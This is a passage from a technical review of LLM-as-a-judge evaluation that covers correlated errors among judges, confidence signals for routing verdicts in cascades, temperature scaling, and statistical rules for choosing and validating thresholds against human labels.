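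*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, an audit of LLM judges from July 2026, measured what correlation does to a jury. Its main juries consisted of repeated verdicts from the same model, with some randomness in the sampling. The researchers compared each jury's accuracy with two predictions. One assumed independent errors. The other gave every item its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters

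α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1),

where p is one judge's accuracy and ρ is the correlation between errors. When ρ is close to 1, nearly every item is one that all the jurors get right or all get wrong.

If each vote is right 80% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of five votes would be right 94.2% of the time. If the errors have a correlation of 0.7, near the values the audit found for MiniMax models, that falls to 80.7%. The audit's results closely followed the prediction that accounts for correlation, which had a median error of 0.8 percentage points on LLMBar. The prediction that assumes independence was off by 7.8 points.

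Repeated verdicts from one model share errors. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, perhaps partly because the researchers gave all the models in a jury the same prompt. All the jurors were LLM judges, so the audit provides no direct evidence about trained evaluators.

### What might cause the overlap

#### Unstated rating conventions

Several judges were too strict on ELLIPSE, possibly because the rubric left out a convention. Of Jev's errors, 99.5% were grades below the human label. Adding one level to every grade would have raised the accuracy of Jev and the three LLM judges to between 47% and 60%, close to a human rater's 51.4%. The ELLIPSE raters had been trained to grade essays by learners in grades 8 to 12. The judges had only the phrase "native-like facility" to define level 5, so they may have applied a much higher standard.

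The two USR panels allow a more controlled comparison because both use the same wording for the criterion of an engaging reply. On PersonaChat, Jev and the LLM judges each matched at most 27% of the labels, and adding one level to their grades would have raised every judge's accuracy to at least 69%. On Topical-Chat, the same change would have made every judge less accurate. The PersonaChat raters gave the top grade much more often, perhaps because they judged each reply against others in the same collection.

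*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* provides some evidence that better instructions can give an LLM judge scoring conventions it lacks. With a minimal prompt, LLM judges' toxicity ratings had an average bias of 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. Detailed scoring instructions and example ratings reduced this to 0.12 but made almost no difference to sentiment ratings, on which the human raters agreed more closely.

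The Decider is the main evidence against this explanation. It received the same ELLIPSE rubric as the other judges, and with a score question it matched 51.0% of the labels, nearly as many as a human rater. Its disclosed training sources don't include ELLIPSE. The rubric alone therefore doesn't make a judge too strict, and Rao and Callison-Burch have no explanation for the Decider's success.

#### Wrong or contested labels

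Some verdicts counted as shared errors appear to be correct. One LFQA answer stated that an SD card needs no power supply. Two of the three raters called the answer entirely accurate, so that became its label. All of the judges, including Jev, called it only partially accurate, and Gemini's explanation identified the false claim.

On the six scale panels with several raters per item, the raters had disagreed on 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors, so many of those labels are open to question. But doubtful labels can't explain all of Jev's errors. On HealthBench, the physicians were unanimous on 11 of 12 confident errors by Jev, yet the LLM judges repeated Jev's answer in 32 of 36 verdicts, compared with 10 expected. Nearly all of Jev's ELLIPSE errors were also in the same direction, which random mistakes in the labels wouldn't produce.

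Labels from LLMs have the opposite effect, because they hide shared errors. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* labelled 553 of its 600 question-and-answer pairs by majority vote among the judges it was testing, where at least 90% of them agreed. An error that nearly all of those judges made would count as a correct verdict.

#### Shared training

Judges may also have learned the same habits, such as a reluctance to give top grades, from overlapping training data. Neither TypeSafe nor the three LLM vendors disclose their data, so Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't check this.

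An evaluator can learn an LLM's mistakes more directly if it is trained on the LLM's verdicts. Perplexity's training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from the same family as Luna, to label synthetic examples for the Decider. Perplexity doesn't disclose how many examples it labelled this way, but about 85% of the training rows come from an existing collection of data sets. The LLM judges repeated fewer of the Decider's confident errors than of Jev's, so there is no sign that this labelling made the overlap unusually large. However, the Decider and Jev differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be conclusive.

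#### Telling the explanations apart

More than one of these causes may be at work, and each suggests a different experiment.

| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated conventions | Give the judges the raters' own instructions and a graded example for each level | All the judges move closer to the labels and share fewer errors |
| Wrong or contested labels | Ask new raters to regrade the shared errors without seeing the labels or verdicts | The new raters side with the judges |
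| Shared training data | Give untrained people the same rubric as the judges | The people don't make the judges' errors |
| Training on LLM labels | Train two copies of one evaluator, one on human labels and one on an LLM's | The second copy repeats more of that LLM's errors |

Rao and Callison-Burch propose versions of the experiments that use graded examples and untrained readers. If untrained readers made the same errors as the judges, that would suggest the rubric is missing information. Li and colleagues reviewed disputed labels, which is an example of regrading. Neither study trained matched evaluators on different labels.

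The remedy for shared mistakes depends on their cause. If the rubric omits a convention, adding it should improve both judges and may make the second one unnecessary. If the labels are wrong, correcting them will change the measured overlap even though the judges stay the same. A different second judge is needed only if the cause is shared training, and its vendor is a poor guide to whether it will make different mistakes.

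## Whether confidence shows which verdict to trust

When two judges make different mistakes, a fusion rule can help only if information available at decision time indicates which judge is right. On HealthBench, a perfect chooser would have gained roughly eight points. The best Jev cascade that Rao and Callison-Burch found gained only two, even with an oracle threshold, because it had only Jev's confidence for deciding which verdict to trust.

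### Calibration and ranking

A judge's confidence can be well calibrated without ranking its errors below its correct verdicts, and the reverse is also possible. The AUROC of confidence measures the ranking. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) specifies that a correct verdict and a wrong one with the same confidence count as half a correctly ranked pair. Such ties matter with LLM judges because they often state the same round number.

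A cascade needs confidence scores that rank items well. Its threshold splits the items by confidence, and rescaling the scores leaves the same possible splits as long as the order doesn't change. If an overconfident evaluator needs a threshold of 0.99 instead of 0.90, a developer can find that out from labelled items. Calibration matters to a cascade only if the developer calculates the threshold from the costs of errors and calls, because that calculation treats confidence as a probability.

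Averaging needs calibration, because an overconfident judge pulls the average too far towards its own verdict. Trusting whichever judge is more confident has the same weakness. On a yes/no question, this rule always gives the same verdict as a plain average with a threshold of 0.5, so an overconfident judge decides some disagreements that the other judge should decide.

Li and colleagues had Jev pick the best of four replies to each of 100 prompts, with the replies in four different orders. Averaging the probabilities over the orders made confidence better at ranking correct picks above wrong ones, raising its AUROC from 0.815 to 0.854, but worsened calibration, raising the expected calibration error from 0.046 to 0.106.

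### Jev's confidence on three benchmarks

The table groups the 4,850 items from RewardBench, JudgeBench and HaluEval by Jev's confidence. The two middle rows are calculated from totals that Li and colleagues report.

| Jev's confidence | Items | Jev right | GPT-6 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 214 | 55% | 70% |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 892 | 71% | 76% |
| 0.90 to just under 1 | 1,412 | 90% | 89% |
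| 1 | 2,332 | 98% | 98% |

Both judges become more accurate as Jev's confidence rises, so items that are hard for Jev tend to be hard for GPT-6 too. GPT-6 is clearly better only where Jev is unsure, and even there its verdict isn't always more trustworthy. Among the 214 items where Jev was least confident, GPT-6 corrected 63 of Jev's 96 errors, but its overall accuracy implies that it was wrong on about 32 items that Jev had right.

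The AUROC of Jev's confidence was 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.83 on HaluEval and 0.73 on JudgeBench. *To Jev or Not to Jev* reports a similar range, 0.71 to 0.88, for a newer version of Jev on five benchmarks of paired replies. Perplexity's Decider had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.90, although its calibration error was twice Jev's (0.038 against 0.019). The weaker Kev-4B had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81, which helps explain why its cascades had to pass most items on.

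#### Errors made with high confidence

A cascade can't correct the first judge's high-confidence errors, because those items never reach the fallback judge. The table covers verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.90, where each judge received the replies in a single order.

| | Jev | GPT-6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the judge's errors, RewardBench | 21% | 41% | 53% |
| Share of the judge's errors, JudgeBench | 12% | 25% | 68% |
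| Error rate of confident verdicts, RewardBench | 2.1% | 3.5% | – |
| Error rate of confident verdicts, JudgeBench | 6.5% | 2.0% | – |

Most of Jev's errors on these pairs therefore fall below the confidence threshold, where a cascade can catch them. But on JudgeBench, Jev's confident verdicts are wrong three times as often as GPT-6's, though it gives only 138 of them in 350 pairs.

Confidence looks like a worse guide on HaluEval, where about 45% of Jev's errors and 85% of GPT-6's had a confidence of 0.90 or more. But many of these "errors" are correct verdicts on wrongly labelled answers. In the 240 answers with reviewed labels, correcting the labels cut the number of errors across all confidence levels from 30 to 10 for Jev and from 32 to 4 for GPT-6.

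### Reversing the order of the answers

A judge's confidence should be low on pairs where its verdict changes when the order of the replies is reversed. Li and colleagues tested for such changes by reversing all 1,850 RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs. Jev's verdict changed on 3.7% of the RewardBench pairs and 11.1% of the JudgeBench pairs, compared with 1.5% and 0.9% for GPT-6.

Jev changed its verdict almost entirely at low confidence. It did so on 46% of the pairs with a confidence below 0.60, but on only 3 of the 1,293 pairs at 0.90 or above. A cascade with a threshold of 0.90 would have sent the other 92 changed pairs to the next evaluator even if Jev had graded only one order.

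Some LLM judges change their verdicts even when confident. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 52% of its changes at a confidence of 0.90 or more, and Qwen3.5 27B made 70% of its changes at that level. Grading both orders and averaging the probabilities helps these judges most. It raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.82 to 0.91 for Gemini and from 0.69 to 0.83 for Qwen3.5, while Jev's stayed at 0.86.

Jev's verdicts stayed the same when the researchers repeated 96 requests exactly, but four of 48 changed when they reworded the rubric. Jev's probabilities also differed by 0.055 on average depending on whether it was asked to choose between two labels or to answer a yes/no question about the same item. That is enough to move some items across a threshold, so a threshold set with one type of question may not suit another.

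### Where the signal weakens

Misleading style lowers Jev's accuracy and makes its confidence a poorer guide to its errors. On RM-Bench, the AUROC of confidence was 0.87 when the better answer was more elaborate, 0.84 when both answers had the same style, and 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborate. In the last group, 7.9% of verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.90 were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate.

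Most of these confident errors had a confidence between 0.90 and 0.99, where Jev was wrong on 52 of the 366 misleading pairs. At 0.99 or above, it was wrong on only 5 of 354. On the misleading pairs, a cascade with a threshold of 0.90 would score one point below GPT-6 alone. A threshold of 0.99 would match GPT-6, but the cascade would send 76% of the pairs to it. A team whose replies come from models trained to sound convincing may therefore need a much stricter threshold than the one it would choose from ordinary chat data.

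Jev and GPT-5.4 did little better than guessing on general prose with no reference to check against, and no confidence threshold helps there. Jev's confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance level. Both judges were badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 0.91 for Jev and 0.96 for GPT-5.4.

The signal can also be weak on a narrow skill. In a later test on five sources of paired answers, the AUROC was 0.57 for pairs that test formatting instructions and 0.69 to 0.81 for the other four sources.

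#### Graded scales

Confidence is less informative when the judge has to pick a level on a scale. On six of the seven panels with scales, Rao and Callison-Burch measured an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70 for Jev and 0.60 to 0.78 for the Decider. On the seventh, ELLIPSE, which contains essays by English learners, the AUROCs were 0.49 and 0.52, so confidence did not help identify wrong grades.

Jev's errors on those essays came almost entirely from grading too strictly. A judge that applies the wrong standard throughout can be just as confident in its wrong grades as in its right ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Decider graded the essays much more accurately and its confidence was hardly more useful.

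For questions with scales, Rao and Callison-Burch used the confidence figure that Jev returns instead of the largest label probability. TypeSafe hasn't published the formula for that figure. The change of measure probably doesn't explain the weaker results, because Li and colleagues found that the two measures ranked items in nearly the same order on their three benchmarks, with rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00.

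*Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (Liu, Fan and Fu, 2026) reports the same difference between types of question. Jev was tested on four benchmarks that together cover up to 47 language varieties. The last two columns give Jev's accuracy on verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.95 and the share of verdicts that reached this level.

| Task | AUROC of confidence | Accuracy at 0.95 or above | Share of verdicts |
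|---|---|---|---|
| Is this exam answer correct? | 0.84 | 99.2% | 28.0% |
| Do the retrieved passages support this sentence? | 0.74 | – | – |
| Which reply is better? | 0.68 | 86.7% | 38.2% |
| Rate this reply from 1 to 5 | 0.60 | 69.3% | 1.7% |
| Rate this summary from 1 to 3 | 0.55 | – | – |

The researchers then passed roughly the least confident tenth of Jev's verdicts to GPT-6.1. On exam answers, accuracy rose from 89.6% to 92.7%, compared with 90.2% when they passed on the same number chosen at random. On pairs of replies, accuracy stayed at 74.6%. GPT-6.1 was no better than Jev at choosing between replies, so even if confidence had picked out Jev's errors perfectly, passing them on might not have helped much.

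The rubric panels have the same problem more severely. The LLM judges repeated Jev's errors most often in its most confident band, where they repeated 80.5% to 92.8% of its wrong answers, depending on the panel. If the errors were independent, they would have repeated 33.6% to 63.7%. A cascade keeps Jev's verdicts in this band, but passing them to the LLM judges would correct few of the wrong ones.

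### Temperature scaling

Developers often calibrate a judge with *temperature scaling*, which Guo and colleagues tested on neural networks in 2017. It uses a single number, the temperature T, to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. If the judge gives option k the probability pₖ, the new probability is

pₖ′ = pₖ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T),

where the sum runs over all the options. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them further apart. On a yes/no question, the formula divides the log-odds by T, so a temperature of 2 turns 0.98 into 0.875. The developer picks the T that gives the lowest *negative log-likelihood* on labelled items, which is the average of −ln(p) where p is the probability given to the correct answer. This measure heavily penalises confident errors.

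Temperature scaling never changes a verdict, because the most probable option stays the same. With two options, it doesn't change the order of items by confidence either. A threshold of 0.90 after scaling with T = 2 passes on exactly the same items as a threshold of 0.988 before it. Temperature scaling can make averages more accurate, but on yes/no questions or pairs it can't improve a cascade more than choosing a better threshold would.

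Li and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each benchmark and tested it on held-out items.

| Benchmark | Fitted temperature | Negative log-likelihood before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 4.45 | 0.496 | 0.304 |
| JudgeBench | 2.15 | 0.449 | 0.475 |
| RewardBench | 0.65 | 0.192 | 0.216 |

Temperature scaling improved Jev's probabilities on HaluEval but made them worse on RewardBench and JudgeBench. The fitting samples were small, with 64 pairs from RewardBench and 32 from JudgeBench, so the fitted temperatures may have been far from the best ones. Part of the gain on HaluEval may come from its wrong labels, because lower confidence reduces the penalty for contradicting them. The RewardBench temperature makes Jev more confident and the other two make it less confident, so a temperature borrowed from another task could make its probabilities worse.

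#### Calibrating a judge that is close to guessing

*CLM-as-a-Judge* shows that calibration helps little in a cascade whose first judge is poor. The open decision model it tested was badly overconfident, with calibration errors of 0.24 to 0.40. A single temperature of 20.1, fitted on labelled items from all six benchmarks, reduced every error to 0.062 or less. At that temperature, a confidence of 0.99 in a choice between two replies becomes 0.56, which is much closer to the judge's accuracy of little more than half.

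Its confidence was still a poor guide to which verdicts were wrong, with an AUROC of about 0.6 on three benchmarks and indistinguishable from chance on the other three. When the cascade sent 93% of the RewardBench pairs to the large judge, it scored 85.4%, compared with 84.8% when the same number were chosen at random. On RM-Bench, random selection did slightly better than confidence (74.9% against 74.1%). The cascade's accuracy depended almost entirely on how many items it sent to the large judge.

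### Other signals

#### The LLM judge's stated confidence

An LLM judge can state its own confidence, and in strong models this is now a useful signal. The AUROC of GPT-6's stated confidence was 0.89 on RewardBench, 0.91 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on HaluEval, at least as high as Jev's. But a cascade can't use GPT-6's confidence to decide whether to call it, because that confidence is available only after the call. It could help a rule that runs both judges on every item, or one that passes GPT-6's low-confidence verdicts to a person.

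A team usually needs to calibrate an LLM judge's stated confidence before averaging it with a decision model's probabilities. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, the calibration errors of four LLM judges ranged from 0.038 to 0.087. Opus 5.5 had the largest error, although it was the most accurate judge on four of the study's benchmarks, including JudgeBench and LLMBar.

*Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) tested up to 18 LLMs and found that stated confidence had become a better signal than token probabilities on the newest proprietary models. Asking the model to guard against overconfidence and to debate with itself improved calibration further, but older models lost some accuracy.

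Smaller open models seem to need a different signal. Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, found that the stated confidence of Qwen3 judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters ranked their errors poorly, and that the usefulness of token probabilities varied with the task and the size of the model. The researchers instead used the model's hidden activations, the internal numbers it computes just before giving its verdict. For each possible verdict c, they calculated

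v(c) = average activations when c was right − average activations when c was wrong.

The closer a new verdict's activations are to the direction of v(c), the more likely the verdict is to be right. This closeness ranked errors better than stated confidence or token probabilities did, for both models on both tasks tested. Measuring it adds almost no computation, but it requires labelled verdicts and access to the model's internals, which services such as Jev and GPT-6 don't provide.

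#### Disagreement between judges

When two judges disagree, at least one of them is probably wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. On RewardBench, Jev and GPT-6 were right on about 96% of the 1,386 pairs where they agreed, but each was right on only about half of the 114 where they disagreed. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was usually right when the two disagreed, but always taking its verdict is the same as using GPT-6 alone.

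Checking whether these two judges disagree also requires running both. Checking for disagreement among simple judges, such as short programs, takes less compute. Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026), in *Codifying the Judge*, had an LLM write 80 short programs that score replies, kept fewer than 20 for each data set, and passed a pair to an LLM judge when the programs' votes were split. This selected pairs better than choosing them at random or by the length of the prompt or replies. With the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 as the fallback, the combination was 5% more accurate than that model alone and judged 2.9 times as many pairs per second. However, the fallback was weak, as the programs alone were about as accurate as the 13-billion-parameter version of the same model.

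Running one judge several times can also reveal unstable verdicts, but not errors that the judge makes every time. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated their own verdicts 86% of the time, while different judges agreed 76% of the time.

#### Distance from the training data

A trained evaluator may be less reliable on items unlike those it learned from. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes one way for a safety classifier to detect them. It represents each input as a vector f and measures the distance from f to the average safe input and to the average unsafe input in the training data:

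d(c) = √((f − μ(c))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ(c))),

where μ(c) is the average for class c and Σ describes how the features vary together. If even the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the input counts as unfamiliar. The uncertainty measure of Xu, Lu and colleagues rests on a similar idea, and it selected pairs for DeepSeek-R1 better than chance did.

But a judge can be uncertain or wrong about familiar material. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared chat models trained with different settings and scored their replies with a group of reward models. As one setting increased, the replies moved closer to the reward models' training data, yet uncertainty about their scores rose. Measuring distance from the training data would probably also miss elaborate wrong answers, since their polished style may be familiar to a reward model. A team also can't measure this distance for a service like Jev,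 whose training data and internal features are secret.

#### A trained router

A developer can train a model, called a *router*, to predict from several signals which verdict to trust. *To Jev or Not to Jev* fitted a logistic regression to seven signals from Kev-4B. The regression detected errors with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.73, no better than the 0.63 to 0.72 of a simpler confidence score. All seven signals came from the same small model, so they may have added little information beyond the simpler score.

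Other results are more favourable but don't involve a trained evaluator. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) trained a router to decide when an LLM judge should reason before answering, and the router beat the tested alternatives on new items that differed from the training data. Lail and Markham routed replies between a small and a large LLM according to how much the small one's repeated scores varied. Routing improved on a single score, but was less accurate than averaging several scores with better criteria, which had a similar or lower cost.

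A router that chooses between two judges also needs labelled items that exactly one of them judges correctly, and these can be scarce. Jev was right and GPT-6 wrong on only nine of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, which gives a router very few examples for learning when to prefer Jev.

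## How to validate a combination rule

Every fusion rule has settings that someone must choose, such as a threshold, a set of weights or a fallback. A team that tunes these settings on a few dozen labelled items, then quotes the rule's accuracy on the same items, will probably overestimate it. The remedy is to choose on some items and measure on others:

1. Draw a random sample of the items the rule will grade in use, and have people label them without seeing either judge's verdict.
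2. Run both judges on the whole sample, including the items a cascade would keep, and split it at random into two parts.
3. Choose the settings on the first part, then freeze them, along with the prompts, the type of question and the versions of both judges.
4. Run the frozen rule once on the second part and compare it with the baselines below.

Related items have to stay in the same part of the split, or the test set will contain near-copies of items used for tuning. HaluEval pairs each question with a correct answer and a made-up one, so Li and colleagues split it by question. Rao and Callison-Burch kept all the grades for each essay or dialogue together.

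### Baselines

The most important baseline is the best single judge. The team should pick that judge on the first part as well, because the top scorer on the second part may have scored highest by luck. The candidates should include the trained evaluator alone and any cheaper LLM the team could use.

The other baseline sends randomly chosen items to the fallback and spends the same amount of money. If the first judge's accuracy is a₁, the fallback's is a₂, and each item has a probability π of going to the fallback, the expected accuracy is

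a₁ + π(a₂ − a₁).

Li and colleagues matched this baseline to their cascade by cost instead of by number of calls, because GPT-6's fee varies from item to item. On JudgeBench, Jev scored 81.0% and GPT-6 scored 93.1%, and the cascade cost about 66% as much as using GPT-6 on every item. Sending random items to GPT-6 for the same cost gives 81.0 + 0.66 × (93.1 − 81.0) = 89.0%. The table shows the same comparison for three benchmarks at a threshold of 0.90.

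| | Random selection | Cascade | Better of the two judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.8% | 92.9% |
| JudgeBench | 89.0% | 92.3% | 93.1% |
| HaluEval | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.4% |

The cascade beat random selection on all three benchmarks, but it beat the better judge only on RewardBench. A team that wants to save money may be satisfied with the results on the other two benchmarks, but it should decide before the test how much accuracy it is willing to lose.

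### Oracle and cross-fitted thresholds

When there are few labels, setting half aside for testing leaves even fewer for choosing the threshold. *Cross-fitting* uses every label for both purposes, but never at the same time. The analyst splits the sample at random, chooses the threshold on one half, tests it on the other, and averages the results over many splits. An oracle threshold, by contrast, is chosen from many because it scores best on the same items used to test it, so chance inflates its score.

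The table shows how much this matters for Rao and Callison-Burch's Jev cascades. Each figure is the cascade's accuracy minus that of the best single judge, in percentage points.

| Panel | Oracle threshold | Cross-fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| HealthBench | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| FED, turns | −5.2 | −7.3 |
| FED, dialogues | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | +0.6 | −0.9 |
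| LFQA | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| USR, Topical-Chat | +0.3 | −0.7 |
| USR, PersonaChat | +1.3 | +0.8 |

Cross-fitting lowered the result by 0.8 points on average and turned two of the five gains into losses. Part of the drop comes from choosing the threshold on half the data, since some halves held as few as 12 essays, replies or dialogues. A team that sets its threshold on the full sample might therefore do slightly better than the cross-fitted result.

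### Two rules for choosing a threshold

Li and colleagues allowed their cascades to lose at most two points of accuracy compared with the fallback. For each candidate threshold, they gave every labelled item a score d. It is −1 if only the fallback is right (a loss), +1 if only the cascade is right (a gain), and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores, d̄, is the cascade's accuracy minus the fallback's. They compared two rules, each of which takes the lowest threshold that passes its test:

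- The *point rule*, which set the thresholds of the cascades described earlier, requires d̄ ≥ −0.02.
- The *lower-bound rule* requires d̄ − 1.645·s/√n ≥ −0.02, where s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of labels.

The second expression is the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. Suppose a threshold produces two losses and no gains on 100 items. The average is −0.02, which the point rule barely accepts. The standard deviation is 0.141, so the lower bound is −0.02 − 1.645 × 0.141/10 = −0.043. The data are compatible with a true loss of 4.3 points, so the lower-bound rule rejects the threshold.

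| Labels | Losses | Gains | Measured difference (points) | Lower bound (points) | Point rule | Lower-bound rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0 | −2.00 | −4.31 | accepts | rejects |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | −1.00 | −2.64 | accepts | rejects |
| 300 | 3 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.95 | accepts | accepts |
| 100 | 2 | 4 | +2.00 | −2.04 | accepts | rejects |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | accepts | accepts |

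With 100 labels, the rule rejects a threshold for a single loss that no gain offsets. It even narrowly rejects a threshold with twice as many gains as losses, because every disagreement widens the interval.

As the last row shows, the formula wrongly treats the result as certain when the cascade and the fallback are equally right on every sampled item, because the standard deviation is then zero. Even if the true loss rate were 3%, a sample of 100 would contain no losses about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ = 0.048). A threshold with a true loss of 2.5 points, which is over the limit, would pass this way in 8% of such samples.

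An exact binomial bound avoids the problem. After n items without a loss, the 95% upper bound on the loss rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or 3.0% for 100 items. A team needs 149 labeled items without a loss to bring the bound below 2%. The bound is conservative because it leaves out possible gains.

#### How many labels are enough

Li and colleagues measured how often each rule chose a threshold that lost more than the permitted two points. They drew a random set of labelled pairs from their 1,850 RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs, chose a threshold on that set with GPT-6 as the fallback, and scored the cascade on the remaining pairs. They repeated this 2,000 times for every rule and sample size. The table shows the results.

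| Rule | 48 labels | 96 labels | 192 labels | 384 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point rule, one threshold | 39.7% | 44.0% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| Lower-bound rule, one threshold | 6.6% | 5.2% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Point rule, one threshold per benchmark | 11.8% | 11.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |
| Lower-bound rule, one threshold per benchmark | 1.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

More labels made the single-threshold point rule worse. On this pool, using Jev for everything scores about two points lower (90.6% against 92.6%), so a rule that allows a two-point loss often ends up at or near that limit, and chance determines whether it goes over. Most overruns were small, and even with 384 labels the loss was below 2.5 points in nine draws out of ten.

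Separate thresholds helped because 81% of the pairs come from RewardBench, where a permissive threshold does no harm. A random draw of 96 pairs contains only about 18 from JudgeBench, too few to rule out a threshold that fails on that benchmark. With 96 labels, the lower-bound rule also cost less with separate thresholds, a median of 34% of GPT-6's fee compared with 42% for a single threshold. These figures may not hold for future items that differ from the labelled ones, because every draw came from the same pool.

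### A live test on new pairs

Li and colleagues then tested the lower-bound rule on data they had not analysed before, and fixed the whole protocol before making any calls. They chose two workloads on which Jev is weak, to find out whether the rule would pass on enough items. The first was 500 pairs from PPE, a benchmark that pairs a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt, covering maths, science, general knowledge, programming and formatting. The second was 270 JudgeBench pairs written by a different model from the one that wrote the earlier pairs.

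Each workload's threshold was set using 100 of its pairs. At 0.90, both samples showed two losses and no gains, so the point rule would have stopped at that threshold. The lower-bound rule raised the threshold to 0.95 for PPE and 0.99 for JudgeBench, the lowest values with no net loss. The cascade then ran live on the other 570 pairs. Afterwards, GPT-6 judged the pairs that Jev had kept, for comparison.

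| Test pairs | Jev alone | Cascade | GPT-6 alone | Passed on | Fee relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE (400) | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench (170) | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |
| Both (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade matched GPT-6 exactly on both workloads, although Jev alone trailed GPT-6 by 14 points. The tie on PPE is partly a coincidence, because the cascade got two more general-knowledge pairs right than GPT-6 did, but one fewer in maths and one fewer in formatting. The interval around the overall difference extends 0.7 points either way.

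A threshold of 0.90 would also have stayed within the two-point limit, losing 0.5 points overall and 1.2 on JudgeBench, at 62% of GPT-6's fee. Per thousand pairs, the stricter thresholds cost an extra $2.26 and avoided about five errors, or roughly 43 cents per error, though that estimate rests on only three pairs. The test confirms that the rule is cautious enough, but not that it needs to be this cautious.

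The evidence that the chosen thresholds cause no losses also comes from few verdicts. Jev kept only 24 of the 100 labelled PPE pairs at a threshold of 0.95 and 8 of the 100 JudgeBench pairs at 0.99. Eight kept verdicts without a loss are still compatible with a loss rate of up to 31%. A rate that high would do little damage while Jev keeps so few pairs, but it would matter if Jev were confident on many more pairs in later traffic.

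The savings must also cover the cost of the labels. The cascade saved about $4.10 per thousand pairs here. If a label costs $1, it takes about 49,000 pairs to recover the cost of the 200 labels used for the thresholds, and more to cover the labels for testing. The test compared the cascade only with Jev and GPT-6, so a cheaper LLM judge might have done as well as either.

### Guaranteed agreement with people

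The lower-bound rule limits the loss relative to the fallback, which may be wrong. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) instead sets a threshold to meet a target for agreement with people. The user chooses the target, such as 90%, and an acceptable risk δ that the threshold will miss it. If no judge in the cascade is confident enough about an item, the system gives no verdict.

The method starts at the strictest threshold on a labelled sample and works down. At each step, it counts the n items with enough confidence and the number k on which the judge disagrees with the human majority. It then finds the largest true disagreement rate R for which

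P(a binomial count with n trials and rate R is at most k) ≥ δ.

The threshold passes if R is no higher than the permitted rate. The procedure stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. With a 90% target, δ = 0.1 and 100 confident items, a threshold passes with five disagreements and fails with six. Because the bound is exact, it stays above zero even when there are no disagreements.

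Stopping at the first failure also guards against luck. Li and colleagues' rule takes the lowest threshold that passes, so each extra candidate is another chance for a bad one to pass by luck. In a *fixed sequence*, which tests the strictest threshold first, the procedure can accept a bad threshold only if the strictest bad one passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

Jung and colleagues tested a cascade of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on pairs of summaries from TL;DR and pairs of chat replies from Chatbot Arena. They repeated each test on 1,000 random splits, with δ = 0.1 and 500 labelled pairs for setting thresholds. Each cell gives the share of pairs that received a verdict, followed by the share of splits on which agreement reached the target.

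| Method | TL;DR, target 90% | Chatbot Arena, target 85% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 judges everything | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% |
| GPT-4, threshold equal to the target | 89.6%, 42.0% | 95.2%, 0.1% |
| GPT-4, lowest threshold whose measured agreement meets the target | 57.7%, 47.5% | 60.9%, 54.4% |
| Cascade with the exact bound | 55.7%, 90.8% | 63.2%, 91.0% |

The third method is a point rule and, like Li and colleagues' rule, it misses its limit about half the time. The exact bound met the target in the guaranteed 90% of splits while judging about as many pairs. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the method in the last row also uses two more judges and sends only some of the pairs to GPT-4.

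The number of verdicts depends on how well confidence ranks the items. Jung and colleagues prompted each judge five times, each time with a different set of labelled examples to imitate an individual annotator, and averaged the probabilities. For GPT-4 on one chat benchmark, this cut the calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095 and raised the AUROC of confidence from 0.64 to 0.72. But on Chatbot Arena, the cascade cost 2.8 times as much as a single GPT-4 call per pair with five prompts, and 0.66 times as much with one. With one prompt, it still judged 60.9% of the pairs.

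The guarantee doesn't cover the pairs without a verdict, which made up 44% of the TL;DR test. Many of these were matters of taste. On Chatbot Arena, an average of 81.5% of annotators agreed with the majority on the pairs the cascade declined to judge, compared with 90.2% on those it judged. A team that needs a verdict on every item must pay people to judge the rest or accept verdicts that the guarantee doesn't cover.

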